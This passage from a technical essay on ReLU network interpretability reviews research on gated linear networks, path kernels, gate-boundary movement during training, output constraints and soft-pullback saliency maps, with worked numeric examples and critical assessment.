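On CIFAR-10, a DGN with the usual order reached 77.4% accuracy when its value network received the photograph and 77.5% when it received a constant 1. Averaged over the other 23 orders, the figures were 77.3% and 77.9%. All four figures for the DLGN were between 75.4% and 76.0%. On CIFAR-100, neither changing the order nor using the constant input lowered accuracy by more than 0.1 points.

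In these tests, the gates and values trained together. In the 2022 follow-up, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues instead trained new value weights using gates from already trained gating networks, with and without the photograph and with and without shuffling. On CIFAR-10, all four versions of VGG-16 were within 0.2 percentage points of the ordinary VGG-16's 93.6% accuracy, and all four versions of ResNet-110 were within 0.5 points of the ordinary ResNet-110's 94.0%.

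This is stronger evidence about inherited gates than the 2020 retraining tests, which used much smaller networks. The gates of a trained ResNet-110 evidently carry enough information about a photograph for a new learner to classify it almost as well. But the comparison had no random-gate control, so it doesn't show how much of that information the gates gained through training.

The path view predicts these results because the neural path kernel doesn't depend on the order of the layers. With a constant input, the feature of a single path h₁ → k₂ is the gate of h₁ times the gate of k₂, whichever the value network applies first. Shuffling the layers therefore relabels the path features without changing the information in them.

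The kernel argument is exact only for infinitely wide value networks. In a finite one, the order of the gate layers can matter because paths share weights. If the gates of layers 1 and 2 are adjacent, the value network has a separate weight for every pair of units from those layers. If shuffling separates these layers, the effect of each pair depends on weights that other pairs also use. The experiments suggest that this restriction reduces accuracy only slightly on these datasets.

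Lakshminarayanan and Singh conclude that the value network learns path by path instead of layer by layer. In 2022, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues added that researchers shouldn't look for meaning in its hidden layers. They compared images of the hidden outputs of three value networks that shared one gating network. The first value network was ordinary, the second had a constant input, and the third had a constant input and was also shuffled. Performance hardly differed, so they argued that the value network doesn't need visually meaningful hidden outputs.

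I think the experiments support only the claim that a value network doesn't need to build features from the photograph layer by layer. Each shuffled network learned its weights with its layers already in shuffled order, so the results don't show that you could reorder the layers after training. The paths also don't learn separately, because they share weights.

The results also don't carry over directly to ordinary ReLU networks, whose later gates depend on features from earlier layers. In a DGN, the gating network still computes gates this way, then passes them to the value network. The DLGN results are more relevant because a DLGN's gating network has no layered non-linear features. They show that a network can classify most CIFAR-10 photographs without such features, but its additional errors may be on the very photographs for which ordinary networks need them.

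### Where the half-spaces move during training

Because the gates of a DLGN have simple boundaries, researchers can follow them during training. Lorik and colleagues did this with an artificial task in which the inputs are points on a circle and the number to predict varies slowly along the top half and quickly along the bottom half. They trained a ReLU network and a DLGN, each with five layers of 16 units, and a DLGN with fixed random gates.

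Both networks with trainable gates reached a low error in about 200 passes through the data. The network with fixed gates needed more than 2,000, and after 8,000 passes its predictions still had rapid wiggles on the top half, where the correct function is smooth. Learning the gates made a large difference in this task, even though the linear weights could eventually fit the training data with fixed gates.

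In a network without biases, the boundary of each half-space is a line through the centre of the circle, and training can rotate this line. After training, many units were on for roughly the top half of the circle, especially in the last layer. Lorik and colleagues display four last-layer units, and three of them were on for this half.

Modest differences in the number of active units lead to large differences in the number of active paths. Suppose 12 of the 16 units in each layer are on for a point at the top and 8 are on for a point at the bottom. Over five layers, the top point has 12⁵ active paths and the bottom point has 8⁵, a ratio of about 7.6. In both the ReLU network and the DLGN, points in the top half came to have far more active paths than points in the bottom half. This pattern appeared by the third pass, when the error had only halved, and then changed little.

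Lorik and colleagues also changed the labels of Fashion-MNIST, the set of clothing pictures. They left five classes unchanged, divided each of the other five into five clusters, and randomly assigned these 25 clusters to five new labels. Again, more paths were active for the classes with simple labels. They suggest that gradient descent allocates paths to the easier parts of a task, and they regard this as a weakness because the harder parts seem to need more.

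They hypothesize that ReLU networks learn features in the same way. The similar path counts support this but don't prove it, because a path count measures only how many paths are active for an input. It doesn't measure the shape of the regions where those paths are active, which can be bent or disconnected in a ReLU network.

*Deep Networks Learn Features from Local Discontinuities in the Label Function*, by Banerjee, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2025), proposes more specifically that training attracts gate boundaries to places where the correct label changes. To test this, Banerjee and colleagues generated labels with a decision tree whose 15 splits are flat boundaries in 100 dimensions. The tree is balanced so that each side of any single split has equal numbers of positive and negative labels. Methods that choose one split at a time therefore have little information for finding the right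 ones.

A DLGN with four layers of 20 units has 80 gate boundaries. Before training, none was within 70 degrees of any split. After training, every split had at least one gate boundary within about 6 degrees, and the split at the root of the tree had 13 within about 17 degrees. Banerjee and colleagues attribute this to the way gates combine along a path. The root split is uninformative across the whole dataset, but crossing it can flip the label inside the region defined by the path's other gates.

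This is good evidence for the attraction, but the trained gates match the tree only partly. Only 36 of the 80 boundaries ended within 17 degrees of any split, so someone who didn't know the tree would have to work out which boundaries matter.

Banerjee and colleagues do this by clustering the boundaries. They use the centre of the largest cluster as the root split, divide the data there, train a new DLGN on each part, and repeat. On a 20-dimensional task, the resulting tree was 93.1% accurate, compared with 96.1% for the DLGN and 90.6% for a ReLU network. On a 100-dimensional task, the tree was 88.2% accurate, the DLGN 94.3% and the ReLU network 82.3%. With 500 dimensions, all three were between 62% and 65%. A tree with 15 splits can require training 15 DLGNs, so the method doesn't extract the whole tree from a single trained network.

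The clustering on the circle in later layers may be partly a product of the DLGN's design, and not something we should expect in a ReLU network. In the decision-tree experiments, first-layer boundaries moved much less than later ones. Banerjee and colleagues attribute this to the way a DLGN multiplies its gating matrices, since it didn't happen when each layer's gates had their own direct weights. A change to the first matrix moves the boundaries in every layer, while a change to the last moves only those in the last layer.

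### Does a readable substitute explain the original?

A DLGN is a different network from the ReLU network it is supposed to help explain. It is trained separately on the same labels and need not reach the same solution. Even with a complete explanation of its gates, we might therefore learn little about the ReLU network.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues cite Cynthia Rudin's argument that simple models built to explain complicated ones are often unfaithful because they don't reproduce the original computation. They claim the DLGN avoids this objection because it rearranges the computations of a ReLU network in a principled way. Their claim would hold for a DGN that copied both the gates and the weights of a ReLU network, since it would compute the same function. But a DLGN removes the ReLUs that shape the gates and then learns new weights. It makes twice as many errors on CIFAR-10, so it can't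 be computing the same function.

Lorik and colleagues call the DLGN a "faithful surrogate" because of similar accuracy on small image datasets and similar behaviour during training. Similar accuracy is weak evidence. On the 20 real tabular datasets that Banerjee and colleagues tested, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) was more accurate than the DLGN on eight, less accurate on nine and equal on three, but these results don't suggest that the forest's trees explain the DLGN.

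*Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer substitute, gated linear networks whose loss matches that of ReLU networks throughout training, though only on small artificial tasks. *Globally Gated Deep Linear Networks* (Li and Sompolinsky) departs further from the original by sharing unlearned gates among all units of a layer. This makes the theory tractable but leaves no learned gates to explain.

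In a direct test, researchers could take a trained ReLU network, find the half-space that best predicts when each gate in its later layers is on, and replace the gate with that half-space. If the network kept its accuracy and gave the same answers, the half-spaces would be a fair explanation of it. Any drop in accuracy would show how much the network depends on bent boundaries. No one seems to have published such a test. The 9-point difference between the DGN and the DLGN on CIFAR-100 suggests that the drop could be substantial, although those two networks learned their gates separately.

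The objection matters less if the DLGN replaces the ReLU network, because an explanation of its gates then describes the model in use. Such a replacement is realistic for tabular data. In Banerjee and colleagues' tests on 20 datasets, the DLGN was more accurate than a ReLU network on 18, tied on one and was less accurate on one, though many of the differences were under one percentage point.

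## What the split shows that the collapsed affine map does not

The collapsed affine map predicts the output near one input as well as any method can, because it is exact everywhere in the input's activation region. It is also compact. For the CIFAR-10 network with three hidden layers of 500 units, the map for one photograph has 30,720 coefficients and ten offsets, while the network has 3.84 trillion paths.

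It is fairer to compare the map with the gates and weights kept separate, since together they determine every path without a list of the paths. The same network has 1,500 gates, so a gate pattern takes less than 200 bytes, compared with about 123,000 bytes for the map at four bytes per number. The weights are the same for every input and need storing only once. We can always compute the map from the weights and a gate pattern, but we can't always recover the gates from the map.

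The map also doesn't specify the inputs it applies to. In the worked network without biases, 2x₁ − 2x₂ is correct for P = (2, 1) and for every other input with x₁ > x₂ > 0. Those inequalities come from the gates' pre-activations and can't be derived from the coefficients 2 and −2.

### Two inputs with the same map

The worked network has first-layer pre-activations x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, second-layer pre-activations h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂, and output k₁ − k₂. The inputs Q = (1, 2) and S = (−2, −1) both have the output 0 and the collapsed map 0x₁ + 0x₂. For Q, k₁ and k₂ both output 3, and the four active paths cancel. For S, both first-layer pre-activations are negative, so no path is active.

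The output is 0 on the whole half-plane where x₁ ≤ x₂. The gate boundary x₁ + x₂ = 0 runs between Q and S, but a plot of the function would show no crease there.

If we change the last output weight from −1 to −0.5, the network returns k₁ − 0.5k₂. Q's output rises to 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, and S's output stays at 0. The table shows the effect in all five activation regions, with T = (2, −1) as an example from the one region we haven't covered yet.

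| Input | Units that are on | Map before | Map after | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P = (2, 1) | h₁, h₂, k₁, k₂ | 2x₁ − 2x₂ | 2x₁ − x₂ | 2 | 3 |
| Q = (1, 2) | h₁, k₁, k₂ | 0 | 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 0 | 1.5 |
| R = (−1, −2) | h₂, k₁ | x₁ − x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | 1 | 1 |
| S = (−2, −1) | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T = (2, −1) | h₁, h₂, k₁ | 2x₁ | 2x₁ | 4 | 4 |

We can predict from the gates which rows will change, because the edited weight multiplies the output of k₂, which is on only for P and Q. The crease between Q and S also becomes visible, because its two sides now have different maps.

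This prediction is exact because the edited weight comes after every gate, so the edit can't flip any. For weights in earlier layers, it holds only as long as no gate flips.

We can measure how much the active contributions cancel without listing any paths. We keep the gates as they are for the input, replace every weight and input coordinate with its absolute value, and run the network again. This gives the sum of the sizes of all active contributions, which is 6 for Q, 0 for S and 12 for P. We then compare this total with the actual output.

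But the total depends on how a network is built, so two networks that compute the same function can have different totals. Suppose we add two identical hidden units to a layer and give them opposite outgoing weights. They cancel for every input, so the total goes up but the function doesn't change. The increase matters to someone who edits or prunes the network, because removing only one of the two units would change the output, but it distracts someone who only wants to know what the network does.

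### What training on one input does to the others

One gradient step from the original weights to raise the output at Q, with a step size of 0.01, changes the output weights from 1 and −1 to 1.03 and −0.97. The weight from h₁ to k₁ rises to 1.03, and the weight from h₁ to k₂ falls to 0.97. Nothing else changes. The first-layer weights of h₁ have zero gradient because its two routes to the output cancel, and those of h₂ have zero gradient because it is off.

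Q's output goes from 0 to 0.36, as intended. P's goes from 2 to 2.36, R's goes from 1 to 1.03, and S's stays at 0. Multiplying the neural tangent kernel's values for Q paired with Q, P, R and S (36, 36, 3 and 0) by the step size gives the same four changes.

The collapsed maps do not determine these numbers. Q and S have the same map, but every derivative of S's output with respect to a weight is zero. If the correct label for S were 1, gradient descent on S alone would make no progress, whereas Q's output would start improving immediately. Gradient descent could begin to improve S's output only if training on other inputs happened to switch on some of S's gates.

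Ordinary gradients with respect to the weights would also show all of this without using paths, but the split shows why the pattern occurs. P and Q share four active paths, all through h₁, while Q and R share only the last weight from k₁.

### One list of path values for every region

The edit to the last output weight changed two maps at once because all five are built from the same eight path values. Sharing these values also restricts which maps can occur together. P and Q have the same gates except for h₂, so their maps differ only by paths through h₂. R's map also consists only of such paths. Every path through h₂ begins with one of its two incoming weights, so both the difference and R's map have coefficients in the ratio of those weights. Before the edit, the difference is (2, −2) and R's map is (1, −1). After it, they are (1.5, −1.5) and (1, −1). The two remain proportional for any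 weights that produce the same five gate patterns.

*Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* turns relations like this into equations that the outputs must satisfy. Take a network without biases that has two inputs, three hidden units and two outputs:

g₁ = max(x₁ − 2x₂, 0), g₂ = max(x₁, 0), g₃ = max(x₂, 0)

y₁ = 2g₁ + g₂, y₂ = g₁ + g₃

When both coordinates are positive, g₂ and g₃ are on, and g₁ is on if x₁ > 2x₂. With g₁ off, the map is y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂. With g₁ on, it is y₁ = 3x₁ − 4x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. With suitable weights, either map on its own could have been any 2 × 2 matrix, but the difference between them comes from g₁ alone, so the two rows of the difference matrix, here (2, −4) and (1, −2), have to be proportional.

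Suppose we don't know the weights, but we do know that the two regions differ only in one gate. We measure the outputs for (1, 1) and (1, 2), where g₁ is off, and recover the first map. In the other region, we measure (5, 2) for the input (3, 1), but for (4, 1) we can read only the first output, which is 8. The two values of y₁ give the row (3, −4). Write the missing row as (c, d). The value of y₂ at (3, 1) requires 3c + d = 2, and proportional rows require

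2(d − 1) = −4c

The solution is c = 1 and d = −1, so the unread output must be 4 − 1 = 3. Without knowing the gates, it could have been any value as far as we could tell.

*Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* proves the general version for networks with one hidden layer and no biases. If t units are on in exactly one of two regions, the difference between the two regions' maps has rank at most t, so at most t of its rows are linearly independent. For example, in a network with four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs, two regions might each have three units on, with two of those units in common. Their maps have 32 coefficients in total, but these can vary in only 26 independent ways.

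The map within a single region is also restricted, because its rank is at most r if some layer has only r units on. The paper conjectures that its equations are the complete set for one hidden layer and two regions. It also suggests that the equations could help with verification, which means proving limits on a network's outputs.

In deeper networks, the number of paths removed is a poor guide to how the map changes. In one example from the paper, switching off a first-layer unit removes six paths. Six separate contributions could change the map by a matrix of rank six, but the actual change has rank one because all six paths pass through the same unit and share weights.

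### Softening the gates in the backward pass

Gates can also help explain the output for a single photograph. Such explanations usually start with one row of A, the gradient of a class's score with respect to the pixels. For large image classifiers, a picture of this gradient mostly looks like noise.

Satkiewicz (2025), in *Tapping into the Black Box*, blames the hard gates. Units with pre-activations of 0.01 and 5 both have a gate of 1, so the gradient passes through them equally. A unit at −0.01 blocks the gradient completely, although a tiny change to the photograph might switch the unit on.

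The remedy leaves the forward pass alone, so the network's pre-activations and predictions stay exactly the same. Only the backward pass changes. For two hidden layers, the exact matrix and its softened version are

A = W₃ G₂ W₂ G₁ W₁

Ã = W₃ G̃₂ W₂ G̃₁ W₁

where G̃ has the number Φ(q/τ) on its diagonal for a unit with pre-activation q. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. The temperature τ sets how gradual the rise is. A row of Ã is called a soft pullback, because it carries a class score back to the pixels. The original version of the work used a sigmoid instead of Φ and called the result an excitation pullback. The revised version, *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, uses Φ with τ = 0.6 for ReLU and also softens max pooling, so that the largest input no longer receives the whole signal.

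The gates along each path now multiply to a number between 0 and 1, which is the path's weight. With τ = 0.6, a gate at q = 0.3 has the value 0.69, so a path through three such gates has weight 0.33. A path through three strongly active units keeps almost its full weight. Soft pullbacks therefore give more weight to strongly active paths, but they also give a little to paths that are almost active.

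At Q, the soft pullback is about (0.10, −0.10), while the exact gradient is (0, 0). The difference comes from h₂, which has a pre-activation of −1 and so a soft gate of about 0.05 instead of 0. For a small change to Q, the output stays at 0, so the exact gradient is right and the soft pullback is wrong. For a larger change, the soft pullback points in a useful direction, since moving from Q to P raises x₁, lowers x₂ and increases the output to 2. At S, the soft pullback is about (0.05, −0.05), so it differs between Q and S even though they have the same exact map.

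### Does a clearer picture give a truer account?

Satkiewicz first tried the method on ResNet50, VGG11 and DenseNet121, three networks pretrained on ImageNet. Changing a photograph in small steps along the pullback for a chosen class produced recognizable features of that class, while the same steps along the ordinary gradient produced barely visible features. A pullback for a golf ball looks different from one for a church, and the features are similar across the three networks.

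The original version treated this as strong evidence that networks rely on patterns people can interpret. But a picture can look better simply because the method smooths away detail, including detail the network uses, so recognizing something in the picture doesn't show that the network depended on it.

The revised version adds measurements on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. It uses ResNet50, VGG11 and PVT, a vision transformer with smooth GELU gates. Infidelity is the most relevant measure. It replaces patches of the photograph with random values and compares the change in score with the change that the explanation e predicts:

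infidelity = average of (e · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

where s is the score and I is the change to the image. Before the comparison, each explanation is rescaled to fit as well as possible, so only its direction counts. Faithfulness correlation asks whether patches with high attribution also change the score more when they are replaced with grey. Monotonicity correlation compares the attribution given to groups of pixels with how much the score varies when those pixels change. Maximum sensitivity is the largest relative change in the explanation when the photograph changes slightly.

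| Measure | Better if | VGG11, gradient | VGG11, soft pullback | PVT, gradient | PVT, soft pullback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | lower | 100.1 | 16.3 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| Faithfulness correlation | higher | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Monotonicity correlation | higher | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Maximum sensitivity | lower | 0.90 | 0.21 | 1.03 | 1.07 |

Soft pullbacks are clearly better on all four measures on VGG11, but on PVT they are better on two and slightly worse on the other two. The path formula also fits PVT less well, because PVT's attention layers compute some of their weights from the photograph. The method blocks the gradient through that computation instead of softening it.

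The infidelity results on VGG11 are evidence that soft pullbacks predict the effect of patch-sized changes better than the gradient does. We should expect the gradient to do badly on these changes, because it is exact within one activation region and replacing a patch almost certainly takes the photograph out of that region. Other ways of looking beyond the region also help. Taking five steps along the ordinary gradient and using the total change as the explanation lowers infidelity to 18.5 on VGG11 and 4.5 on PVT. Five steps along soft pullbacks lower it further, to 5.6 and 1.6, so softening still adds something.

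A low sensitivity is much weaker evidence. If τ were enormous, every soft gate would be one half for every photograph, so a network without max pooling or attention would have the same explanation for all photographs and a perfect sensitivity of zero. In Satkiewicz's tests, making the softening of max pooling much sharper improves infidelity on both convolutional networks but makes the explanations less stable, so no single setting is best on both measures.

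Another check is whether explanations for two classes differ, as they should. Satkiewicz takes it from work by Sixt and colleagues on why many methods that modify the backward pass fail. It computes the absolute correlation between the explanation for the correct class and that for a random other class. On VGG11, the reported average for soft pullbacks is 0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.33. Numbers between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.06 can't have a standard deviation above about 0.24, so the figures are probably averages of signed correlations, in which positive and negative values cancel. The typical size of a correlation would then be about 0.3 for both soft pullbacks and ordinary gradients, so this check doesn't favour either.

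Satkiewicz also hypothesizes that soft pullbacks work because the strongly active paths for each input mostly settle early in training. From then on, the network would behave roughly like a kernel method with fixed path features, plus noise from the weaker gates. The soft pullback would show the underlying model with much of that noise removed.

The measurements above don't test this, because they all use fully trained networks. Pérez-Corral and colleagues found that gate flips die down well before weight updates do, which fits the hypothesis. Lakshminarayanan and Singh's results fit it less well. They took gates from six stages of training, and gates from each later stage gave a new learner better accuracy. The hypothesis could still be right if the late improvement came from weakly active paths, but then those paths would be more than noise.

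One could test the hypothesis directly without listing the paths, because in a fully connected network the cosine similarity between an input's soft path gates at two stages of training is the product of the similarities in each layer. If every layer's soft gates had a similarity of 0.9, the path gates would have a similarity of 0.73 with three hidden layers but only 0.005 with fifty. So in a very deep plain network, the path gates can stay nearly the same only if the gates in each layer barely change. Satkiewicz leaves the investigation to future work, and no independent group seems to have tested either the method or the hypothesis.

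### What the split leaves unexplained

We can't tell what a gate responds to just from knowing that it is on, and the bent boundaries of gates in later layers make this hard to describe. A gate's position in its layer is also arbitrary, because we could reorder the units along with their weights and get the same function. We therefore can't compare the gate patterns of two separately trained networks unit by unit.

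The split doesn't produce a short list of important paths. The single largest contribution is easy to find by going through the layers in order and keeping only the strongest route into each unit, but large contributions may be a poor guide to the output. For P, the four contributions largest in magnitude are 2, −2, 2 and 2, which add up to 4, while the other four add up to −2. Keeping only the largest half of the paths would therefore give twice the correct output.

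We also usually can't remove one path to see whether it matters, because setting a weight to zero removes every path that uses it. In the CIFAR-10 network above, a single weight between the first two hidden layers belongs to 1.5 million paths to each output.

Finally, the split often can't say whether a change in the output came from the gates or from the values. Suppose training changes the weight from x₁ to h₂ in the worked network from 1 to 3. For Q, the pre-activation of h₂ rises from −1 to 1, so the unit switches on, and the output goes from 0 to 2. We can try to divide this change by combining old and new parts:

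| | Old path values | New path values |
|---|---|---|
| Old gates | 0 | 0 |
| New gates | −2 | 2 |

Changing only the path values leaves the output the same, because h₂ is still off. Changing only the gates lowers the output to −2. If we change the values first, they contribute 0 and the gates contribute 2. If we change the gates first, they contribute −2 and the values contribute 4. Both breakdowns are arithmetically correct, and nothing in the network makes either one the right choice, because a single weight changed the gate and the values together.
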